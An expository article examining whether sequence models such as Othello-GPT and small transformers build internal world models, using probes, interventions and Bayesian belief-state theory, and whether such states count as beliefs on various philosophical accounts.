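# World models inside sequence models, and whether they are evidence of belief

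## Sequence models, probes and the dispute over surface statistics

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence. The items, or tokens, can be pieces of words, symbols in a computer program or moves in a board game. Large language models are the best-known example. Researchers have found that the numbers some of these networks compute while making a prediction also contain information about the situation the tokens describe, such as where the pieces are on a board or what value a variable holds in a running program. This internal structure is often called a "world model". Some people take it as evidence that the network has something like beliefs, while others think the idea rests on a misunderstanding of what prediction requires.

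### Predicting the next token

A sequence model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained language model gives "Paris" a high probability. Training computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, to lower the loss. Training repeats these steps over an enormous number of tokens, without labels that specify what the tokens refer to.

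Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, information written by one layer can remain readable many layers later. Some components of a layer work on one position at a time. Others, called attention heads, copy information between positions. A "causal mask" limits them to the current and earlier positions, so the network cannot use the token it is meant to predict. After the last layer, the vector at the final position is converted into a score for each possible next token. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations.

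Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe a small circuit that moves information between token positions. In the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer records in the residual stream at "sat" that the preceding token was "cat". In a later layer, another head, working at the second "cat", finds that position and copies "sat" from it, which raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The circuit works just as well on made-up words, so it is a general procedure and not a memorised phrase, but it contains no information about cats or mats.

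### The dispute

Surface statistics are regularities among tokens that a model can use without representing whatever produced them. Nobody doubts that sequence models use these regularities, but there is a dispute over whether they do anything else.

Sceptics can point to many earlier models that relied on shortcuts. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes an image classifier for skin lesions that tended to label a photograph malignant if it contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in its training set. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cite a similar case in a language model. BERT did remarkably well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when other researchers added examples that each negated one part of an original example.

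Bender and Koller themselves argue from principle. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intents, which concern things outside language. They conclude that a model that learns only from form has no signal from which to learn this relation. In their illustration, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, learns to predict one speaker's replies, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. The octopus can manage small talk, and can even respond to a description of a coconut catapult with vague praise. But when the other speaker, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

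Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable advice, so the quality of the answer no longer separates the two sides, and the argument has shifted to how the models produce it. In a second thought experiment, someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller hold that the code alone does not include information on how to execute it. They grant that GitHub also contains unit tests, which state what output a given input should produce, but answer that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret such tests, and that the learner would then be using more than form. That requirement looks like the weak point in their argument. If text is full of traces of what lies behind it, researchers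 can test whether a plain next-token predictor can pick them up.

Later sceptics focused less on meaning and more on how the models work. Mitchell quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who credit language models' success largely to "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of training text. Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, objects that language models work without the explicit records of entities, places and properties that any video game keeps. Mitchell also quotes an opposing view from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls text "a projection of the world" and holds that predicting it accurately leads a network to learn about that world. In a 2022 survey, researchers in natural language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text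 could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Accurate predictions can't by themselves show whether a network has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the program had a model of the game. Researchers therefore have to examine the network's internals. Finding that a network tracked a game board would refute the claim that it used surface statistics alone, but not Bender and Koller's thesis about meaning, because the network might still lack communicative intents.

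### Three things called a world model

The phrase covers at least three different things, and much of the quarrelling comes from sliding between them.

One kind of world model is a lasting map, a set of facts that training stores in the weights and that stay the same across inputs. If researchers can recover a city's rough latitude and longitude from a language model's activations whenever the city's name comes up, the model has a map in this sense.

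Another is a current state, which applies only to the sequence at hand, such as the position of the white knights after twelve moves of a particular chess game. The model has to update this state as tokens arrive, which researchers call "state tracking".

There are also rules for how states change. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes them as a function, *S*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*S*ₜ, *A*ₜ), in which the next state depends on the present state and the action taken. In chess, these rules cover how a knight moves and what happens to a piece when a knight lands on its square.

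Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. A network might represent the board accurately after every move but compute it through thousands of special cases, without using anything like the compact rule in a rulebook. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg want a minimal set of criteria, so they limit their definition to the representation of states and leave the effects of actions to later work. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, "world model" usually means a component that engineers build to predict the next state.

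Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, sorts models by the questions people can answer with them, and Mitchell explains the scheme using the solar system. A printed map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows the planets' relative positions at different points in their orbits. Predicting how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. Mitchell finds some evidence of map-like and orrery-like structure in language models, but little of detailed causal simulation.

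### Othello, and why the move list is not the board

Much of the evidence comes from Othello, a game for two players on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the centre, two of each colour, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken straight line (along a row, a column or a diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the discs caught in this way flip to the player's colour. Here is a short opening, with the starting position that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used:

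| Move | Disc flipped | Black holds | White holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | D4, E5 | D5, E4 |
| Black E3 | E4 | D4, E3, E4, E5 | D5 |
| White D3 | D4 | E3, E4, E5 | D3, D4, D5 |
| Black C4 | D4 | C4, D4, E3, E4, E5 | D3, D5 |

A sequence model trained on this game receives only "E3, D3, C4". The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, but "D4" is not in the list and never can be, because the centre squares are full from the start. If Black had played C2 on the third move, D3 would have flipped and D4 would have stayed white. C4 was legal only because White's previous move had turned D4 white. So a disc's colour depends on the colours of other discs at each move, which depend in turn on earlier flips.

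Li, Hopkins and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, since a square outside the centre is occupied only if its name has appeared in the move list. Colour is harder to determine. Even the colour of a newly placed disc can't always be worked out by counting turns, because under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* a player who cannot flip any discs forfeits the turn, and the move list contains no token for a pass.

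### Probes and interventions

Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) explains the two main research tools with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their moves in a game of Othello. It never sees the board, but it begins to call out legal moves of its own. One day the friends find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches their game. One of them rearranges the seeds, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position.

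A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to read a chosen variable, such as the colour of the disc on D4, from the activations of a network whose weights they keep fixed. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg let *w* be the state of the world, α(*w*) the tokens it gives rise to, and *f*₁ the network up to some layer. The activations contain a model of the world if there is a simple readout *g*, which is the probe, and a simple description φ of the world, such that *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*), at least approximately. The readout must be simple because, as Mitchell (2025) argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, activations might hold only a compressed copy of the move list, and a powerful enough probe could work out the board from that. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore count a world model as learned only if an equally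 simple readout fails on the raw input. Plain counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough geography, so finding city locations inside a language model does not by itself show that the network did anything to put them there.

A probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the word plays no part in how the pond behaves. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers intervene, deliberately changing activations during processing to see how the output changes. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable, in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. When they held the neuron at zero, the network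 wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. Another common method is activation patching, in which researchers save a model's activations on "The capital of France is" and swap one of them into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", the swapped component carries information that the model uses. The output has to change in the way the hypothesis predicts, since almost any crude change to a network will alter its output somehow.

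### Why games, and the chess forerunner

Games suit these tools because the moves and rules completely determine the true state. A short program can compute the board after any list of moves, so researchers can score a probe square by square, check whether each predicted move is legal, and work out what the model should do if a disc were a different colour. Ordinary text doesn't allow such exact checks, and a newspaper article leaves out most of the world it describes, so success on a board doesn't guarantee success on prose.

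The forerunner of this research was *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), in which Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games. The games were written in a notation that gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. This notation let them test the model without training a probe. They supplied the first part of a game that was not in the training data, added "f1", and checked whether the model's top prediction for the next token was a square that the piece on f1 could legally reach. After 51 to 100 moves, the prediction was legal 97.7% of the time when the prompt gave the square of the piece that actually moved next, and 91.9% for other movable pieces. With 15,000 training games, the first figure was 74.0%.

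They also tested whether the model could locate a piece, apart from predicting where it might move. They trained a version on games in which a letter for the type of piece preceded a random 15% of the moves. Given a game without these letters, followed by an "N" for knight, the model had to name the square of a knight that could move. It was correct in every test for the type of piece that moved next, and in 99.6% of tests for other types. The labels in training gave this version some help that the plain one lacked. Still, a table of common continuations seems unlikely to locate the knights fifty moves into a game absent from the training data.

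All of this evidence comes from outputs, and Toshniwal and colleagues did not examine how the network represented the board internally. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did so for Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves, using both probes and interventions. Kenneth Li declines to say whether the crow "understands" what it hears, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would rather drop talk of understanding and ask only about world models. Suppose that a network represents the disc on D4 as black, and that changing this representation changes its next move exactly as the rules of Othello require. This still leaves the question of whether the network believes that the disc is black.

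## What an internal state must do to count as a belief

Suppose an Othello game starts from the position used in the last section, with Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. (The standard set-up has the colours the other way round.) Black plays D6, White plays E6 and Black plays F6. The last move traps White's new disc between D6 and F6 and turns it black. White can now legally play only C4, C6 or E7. If the disc on E6 had stayed white and the rest of the board were the same, White could play C4, C6 or G6, but not E7.

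Suppose a sequence model has received these three moves, and a probe of its activations gives the reading "E6 holds a black disc". Whether the model believes this depends on what the state that produced this reading does inside the model, and on what a belief is, which philosophers still dispute.

### Accounts of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. People can believe something without thinking about it, such as that they have heads. Most philosophers treat a belief as an attitude towards a proposition, and people can have other attitudes towards the same proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore holds that finding a proposition inside an AI system is not enough to show that the system believes it. The system might represent "E6 is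 black" as a fact, as a goal, or as a supposition about where some line of play would lead. Chalmers also distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which people keep while asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at a given moment. A neural network would store dispositional beliefs in its weights, while occurrent beliefs would appear in its activations. The E6 state could only be an occurrent belief, because it belongs to one game.

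Representationalists, who are probably the majority among philosophers of mind, hold that believing E6 is black means having an internal representation with that content that plays a belief-like role, so the system must be able to use it in reasoning and in choosing means to its ends. Jerry Fodor thought that such representations were sentences in a "language of thought". Others think they can resemble maps, on which moving one mountain changes its distance from everything else. Either way, researchers would have to find an internal state that varies with the disc on E6 and show what that state does. A single state of this kind might not be enough. Fred Dretske discussed marine bacteria whose internal magnets guide them away from toxic, oxygen-rich surface water. He thought the magnets represent a direction but the bacteria have no beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of representational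 systems acquired partly by learning.

Dispositionalists treat internal structure as incidental. On their account, believing that E6 is black means being disposed to act as though it were, for instance by agreeing when someone says so. The Encyclopedia gives the hypothetical example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States, becomes a football fan, and behaves normally in every way. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on in his head. A dispositionalist would likewise judge whether the Othello model has beliefs by its behaviour over a wide range of circumstances, and a probe would add little to that evidence.

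A belief rarely determines behaviour by itself. Someone who likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home even when sure of rain, and a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had good reason to say nothing. Many dispositionalists now also count private dispositions, such as a tendency to feel surprise. If those are essential, a sequence model could not qualify as having beliefs just by making legal moves in a game, however many it made.

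Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they ask which beliefs and desires would best predict it if the system were rational. Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in patterns that such predictions capture, so he accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have them. He and Donald Davidson both allowed that two incompatible interpretations might fit equally well, with no fact about which was correct. This could easily happen with an Othello model. "It wants to make a legal move and believes that E6 is black" may predict its choices no better than "it wants to continue the record and believes that E7 often comes next". Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, but David Lewis, as Chalmers explains, gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the subject, which for a neural network would include its activations.

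Evidence of the interpretationist kind now exists for language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 different questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. From some of a model's answers, they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, its supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. They required the chance of choosing an action to change in only one direction as the number rose, because without a limit like this a single real number can encode any behaviour. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time.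 Weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder leave open whether interpretationism is true. An interpretationist could count their result as direct evidence of belief, but a representationalist would want to know what inside the model made its answers coherent. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds a similar division by examining the theories themselves. It concludes that interpretationism and every viable form of dispositionalism that considers only behaviour imply that language agents (programs built around a language model) have beliefs and desires.

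### Information, use and error

Many things carry information without having beliefs. People can estimate a tree's age by counting its rings, as the US standards agency NIST explains in *How Do You Measure the Age of a Tree?*, but the tree doesn't use the rings to keep track of its age. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) similarly points out that a person can tell from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, though the snow itself knows nothing about wildlife.

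Information about E6 is just as easy to obtain, because the move list determines what is on that square. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a probe that had learned the rules of the game could correctly identify what is on a square even if the model did not represent the state of that square.

Many philosophers of cognitive science accept three conditions for representation, which Harding turns into tests for neural networks in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

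An internal state carries information about a property if a probe can predict that property from the state on new inputs. The mutual information, *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*), is the uncertainty about a property *Z* minus the uncertainty that remains once the activations *h* are known. If square E6 is equally likely to be black, white or empty, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a loss of 0.1 bits would show that the activations carry at least 1.48 bits about E6. Carrying information is not enough for belief, since tree rings also carry information about a tree's age.

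To test whether a model uses its information about a property, researchers erase only that information and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a language model continuing the phrase "the man with the children". If an edit meant to erase the difference between singular and plural takes the model from 99% "is" to an even split between "is" and "are", that suggests the model was using the information. If the edit makes "was" the most likely continuation instead, it has disturbed something else. In the Othello position, an edit that erased only whether the disc on E6 was black or white should make the model equally likely to play E7 or G6, without changing the probability of C4 or C6. If the model also stopped predicting C4, the edit would probably have damaged its information about other squares.

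To test for misrepresentation, researchers look at the model's mistakes. Suppose the model proposes the illegal move G6, and the probe reads the disc on E6 as white when it is black. Researchers change only the model's internal state for E6, setting it to "black". If the model then proposes the legal move E7 instead of G6, it had been misrepresenting the disc. A model with no information about E6 could make the same mistake, but it would have no wrong state to correct. Tree rings don't meet this test, because a missing ring can mislead a person counting them but doesn't cause the tree to make a mistake.

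*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) drops this condition. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will still serve a driver who keeps to them, and an accurate map will reliably mislead someone who holds it the wrong way round. So we can't always explain success by accurate representation or failure by misrepresentation. That seems a good reason not to build misrepresentation into a definition. The correction test is still valuable as evidence, because it uses a suspected state to explain errors that researchers didn't create.

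### Representation or table look-up

Yetman holds that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman takes no position on whether each condition is necessary.

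Yetman concludes that the rival explanation of Othello-GPT's legal moves, a look-up table of memorised games, is not plausible. A look-up table pairs inputs with outputs and retrieves answers without working them out, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. If Othello-GPT worked this way, it should fail on games unlike those in its training data. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a version on games that omitted a quarter of the game tree, then tested it on ordinary games. Its moves were legal 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the standard version.

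A sceptic can propose approximate retrieval instead of an exact lookup table. Imagine a translation program that sorts English words by the pairs of letters in them. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but it shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the program translates it as *chaton*. Approximate retrieval can therefore extend to new inputs. Yetman replies that the program's categories are themselves learned representations of features of the input, so the sceptic has only described one way in which representation might work. The reply is fair, but categories based on letter pairs represent spelling rather than kittens. A network that grouped Othello games by similar runs of moves would likewise represent something about move lists, and perhaps nothing about the disc on E6.

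Yetman agrees that behaviour can't settle such questions. For example, Maha is driving home by a memorised route when she gets a call asking her to collect the children from school, and she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every street, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Her arrival alone doesn't show which of these she did. Yetman argues that some language-model behaviour does depend on representations, but does not say whether any of them are beliefs.

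### Answering to the truth

A false belief is defective just because it is false, which is one thing that sets beliefs apart from other representations. Hofweber and colleagues observe that a person who is not the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake in imagining that they are, but would be mistaken to believe it. The same researchers doubt that training on text alone can give a model's internal states this standard of correctness.

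In Othello, a model might represent E6 as black before Black has played F6, because it is computing what F6 would do. That state would be a supposition, and it would not be an error even though the disc was still white. To distinguish belief from supposition, researchers would therefore need to check whether the state appears only when the disc on E6 is actually black, or also when a black disc there is only a possibility.

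### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives the most developed list of requirements for belief in language models. It begins with the problem that the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over to these models. One method asks a person for the probability *x* of some claim, then pays them 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. Someone who is 70% confident expects 79 cents from saying 0.7 and only 70 cents from claiming certainty, so they have a reason to answer honestly. A language model can't receive the money, and it's unclear that it would care. However, researchers can inspect and edit every number inside it. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that Herrmann and Levinstein underestimated how informative behaviour is, but the paper's case for using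 internal evidence still holds.

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a way that a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to decide what to output. They set four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a different degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. The criteria need some adjustment for E6, because a record of one square is much narrower than a general mark for truth.

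Accuracy requires that what researchers decode is mostly right on questions where they would expect the model to have true beliefs. Beliefs can explain a model's success only if many of them are true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement to Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter of an unknown language starts by assuming that its speaker is right about whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy. Accuracy alone cannot establish that the decoded property is truth, because other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online, can coincide with truth in any usable set of test sentences. Some probes for truth, for example, stopped working when researchers added negated sentences.

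A probe for the colour of E6 might likewise be right in most games by detecting who placed the disc there. In the game D6, E6, F6, it would output "white", because White played E6, although the disc is now black. A state that met the criterion would give the right colour in unseen games, including those where the disc had flipped several times.

The marks should also be coherent. Beliefs should be close to logically consistent, or degrees of belief should come close to obeying the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. If the method applies to "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also apply to the two joined by "and". Without some coherence, it would be hard to say what the model believed. In Othello, the nearest thing to rewording is a different order of moves that leads to the same position, and the reading for E6 should be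 the same for both orders. Separate probes for "black", "white" and "empty" should also give probabilities that add up to about one. (A single probe that chooses among the three can't test this, since its probabilities add up to one by design.) The state would fail if "E6 is black" and "E6 is white" often both came out as likely.

Even perfect coherence would not be enough to make a state a belief, because states that are not beliefs can also be coherent. A state that always described the board one move late would never contradict itself, but after F6 it would wrongly represent E6 as white. Perfect coherence is also too much to expect. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities its probes read from language models were rarely exactly coherent, but that most needed only modest adjustment to become so. *When Agents Say One Thing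 and Do Another* (2026) distinguishes this kind of coherence from a match between a model's stated beliefs and its decisions, and allows that a model may have one without the other.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If it does, researchers can use it where they don't already know the answer, which is much of the point of measuring beliefs. For E6, the same probe should work in the opening and near the end of the game, and the same general scheme should work for other squares. Needing a new probe for every stage of play would count against calling the state a belief. A direction in the activations that meant "black" after one move and "white" after the next would also count against it, unless someone found another description under which its meaning stayed constant. Uniformity isn't enough to establish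 belief, because a probe could just as uniformly detect which squares had changed most recently.

Use requires that the model tend to draw on the state, in a role suited to belief, when it determines its output, because we ordinarily think that beliefs guide action. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If an edit pushes "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that belief. In the Othello position, changing "black" to "white" on E6 should make E7 less likely and G6 more likely, while C4 and C6 remain available. If the edit changed nothing, or made the model play worse in general, the state would have failed this test. Yetman notes that a network may have a second mechanism that produces the same output, so a null result isn't conclusive.

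Use alone is also not enough for belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to representations of emotion in language models. It finds the strongest evidence for use but nothing that corresponds to accuracy, because there is no fact that an emotion representation gets right. So a state can affect what a model does without being about how things are. Othello makes use easy to test, because the rules determine which moves should become legal or illegal when the represented board changes, but picking legal moves is only one use. A person who believes that E6 is black can also use that belief to answer a question, make a plan and explain a move.

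Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require beliefs to be stable over time, though they think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a single conversation. In a game, the reading for E6 would then have to stay the same until a move flips the disc.

### The objection from usefulness

All four criteria serve partly to help researchers find beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say they want a state that plays a belief-like role in the model and is useful to the people interpreting it. One may object that what a system believes shouldn't depend on what is convenient for observers. They admit, for example, that reasonableness might in principle be a better requirement than accuracy, since a model trained on falsehoods could have false but well-supported beliefs. They prefer accuracy because it is easier to test and does more to explain success. They also call uniformity a pragmatic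 requirement, and grant that a model that tracked truth in some elaborate, piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation.

They defend the criteria as suited to situations in which researchers have unusually good access to a system's internals but know little about its aims. The criteria also have a basis beyond usefulness, since Davidson and Lewis required charity and coherence before attributing beliefs to anyone. The standard for uniformity will change as methods improve, so a state that looks scattered today may turn out to follow a rule.

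This defence works better for positive findings than for negative ones. A state that met all four criteria would be a strong candidate for belief on most accounts, but if a state failed the uniformity criterion, researchers might just have been using the wrong probe. The objection also has less force for interpretationists, who think that having beliefs is a matter of being usefully interpretable, than for representationalists, who think the beliefs are there whether or not anyone can find them.

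The accounts could therefore disagree about E6 even if every experiment succeeded. Suppose the state is accurate, coherent and uniform across the board, and editing it changes the model's moves exactly as the rules require, but the model can use it only to choose legal moves. It would count as a representation under Harding's and Yetman's conditions. Whether it also counted as a belief would depend on whether a belief must be usable for more than choosing legal moves.

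## Why predicting a sequence can require tracking a hidden state

To predict a sequence well, a system has to retain some facts about the past, and the process that produces the sequence determines which ones. This mathematical point is older than transformers. It helps explain why training would give an Othello model an internal state for the disc on E6, even though the model receives only the names of moves.

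### Which histories can share a state

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, asked how much of the past a predictor can forget without losing accuracy. If two histories give different probabilities to anything that might follow, an ideal predictor has to keep them apart. If they give the same probabilities to every possible future, of whatever length, it can merge them. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the resulting groups of histories "causal states". They proved that a predictor that remembers only the current causal state does as well as one that remembers everything, and that no other grouping does as well with less memory. Any grouping that ties with this one is essentially the same grouping. (The Myhill–Nerode theorem groups sequences in a similar way when all that matters is which continuations are valid.)

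When two Othello players choose at random among their legal moves, the possible futures of a game depend only on the position and whose turn it is. A predictor can therefore use the same state for two orders of play that lead to the same position with the same player to move, but it must use different states for positions that lead to different futures. An ideal predictor of these games would keep track of the position, even though its data contain no description of the board.

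Merging is safe only if the whole futures match. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the example of a sequence that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the random bit comes next. After "10", the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the fixed 0. Either way, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and has only a one in four chance of being 0 in the second. (Connect 4 hides its state even better, since most columns stay open whatever discs they hold.)

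### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model is a process whose states an observer can't see. At each step it emits a token and either moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Often the tokens don't reveal for certain which state the process is in.

Suppose someone behind a screen tosses one of two coins and calls out each result. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. After each toss, the person has a 10% chance of switching to the other coin. A listener starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to coin A being the one in use.

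The first call is heads. The probability of having coin A and getting heads was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and for coin B it was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability that the coin was A rises to 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The person may then swap coins, which lowers the probability of A to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. The next call is tails. The probability of having coin A and getting tails was 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148, and for coin B it was 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.208, so the probability of A falls to 0.148/0.356, or about 0.42.

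Mathematicians call such a distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far, a Bayesian belief state. If η is the current distribution, written as a row of numbers, then after a token *x* the new one is

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, if in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. Dividing by η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**, the sum of the new row, makes the probabilities add up to one. For heads, the table's rows are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18), which turn (0.5, 0.5) into (0.74, 0.26), the same result as before.

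A tally of heads and tails would not be enough, because the order matters. Coin A has a probability of 0.58 after tails then heads, but 0.42 after heads then tails. The listener also needs to know the coins' biases and how often they swap. A network would store these lasting facts in its weights and the changing probability of coin A in its activations. In Othello, the moves and the rules determine the position, so the belief state puts all its probability on one board.

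The coins also show why finding a belief state might prove little. If the probability that the coin is A is *p*, the next toss lands heads with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Each number can be calculated from the other, so any network that predicts the tosses correctly will contain *p* in some form.

### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues tested the theory on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. In one version, the process stays in the same state 70% of the time, and 60% of the time it emits the token that matches the state it has just entered. An observer who starts with equal probabilities would, after the first token, assign 0.6 to the state that matches it and 0.2 to each of the others.

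Each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one of the three hidden states. Each token's update squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeated updates produce copies within copies, so the possible belief states form a fractal. This gave Shai and colleagues a very specific prediction to check.

They trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream for every possible input. They then trained a linear probe to read the correct belief states from these numbers. The probe's outputs formed the fractal when plotted.

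A linear probe of 64 numbers can produce a striking picture by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. These controls make an artefact unlikely. But as with the coins, the network might have represented only the probabilities it was going to output, because Mess3's belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other.

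Shai and colleagues' second process avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these belief states. These matched the distances between the true belief states with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, but matched the distances between next-token probabilities with an *R*² of only 0.31. So the network represented histories differently even when they led to the same next-token probabilities.

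Shai and colleagues, however, could recover these belief states only by combining the activations of all the layers, and no single layer represented them well. This is consistent with the theory, because the final layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token. But it is weaker evidence than a readout from one layer, since no component of a transformer reads all the layers at once. The linear form isn't inevitable either, because they cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts this process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues didn't edit the representations, so their experiments didn't test whether the network used them.

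### How attention approximates the update

In Bayesian updating, each new belief state depends on the one before, but an attention layer handles all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how one-layer transformers get around this difficulty on Mess3.

They found that attention treats each earlier token as separate evidence. It starts from the probabilities an observer would have without any tokens, computes how much each token alone would change them, and adds up the changes. Older tokens count for less because the hidden state has had more time to change. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*, a token's weight is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* for each step into the past. In the version above, *x* is 0.15, so the factor is 0.55.

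In the coin example, this shortcut works well for some sequences and fails for others. After heads and then tails, the heads alone would raise the probability of coin A by 0.24 and the tails alone would lower it by 0.30, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.30 = 0.44, close to the correct answer of 0.42. But after two heads the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 1.04, which is impossible for a probability. In the Mess3 transformers, the part of the layer that works on one position at a time corrected such sums. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the fractal after the attention step was close to the one their formula predicted, and that the later, position-by-position step reshaped it into the fractal of true belief states.

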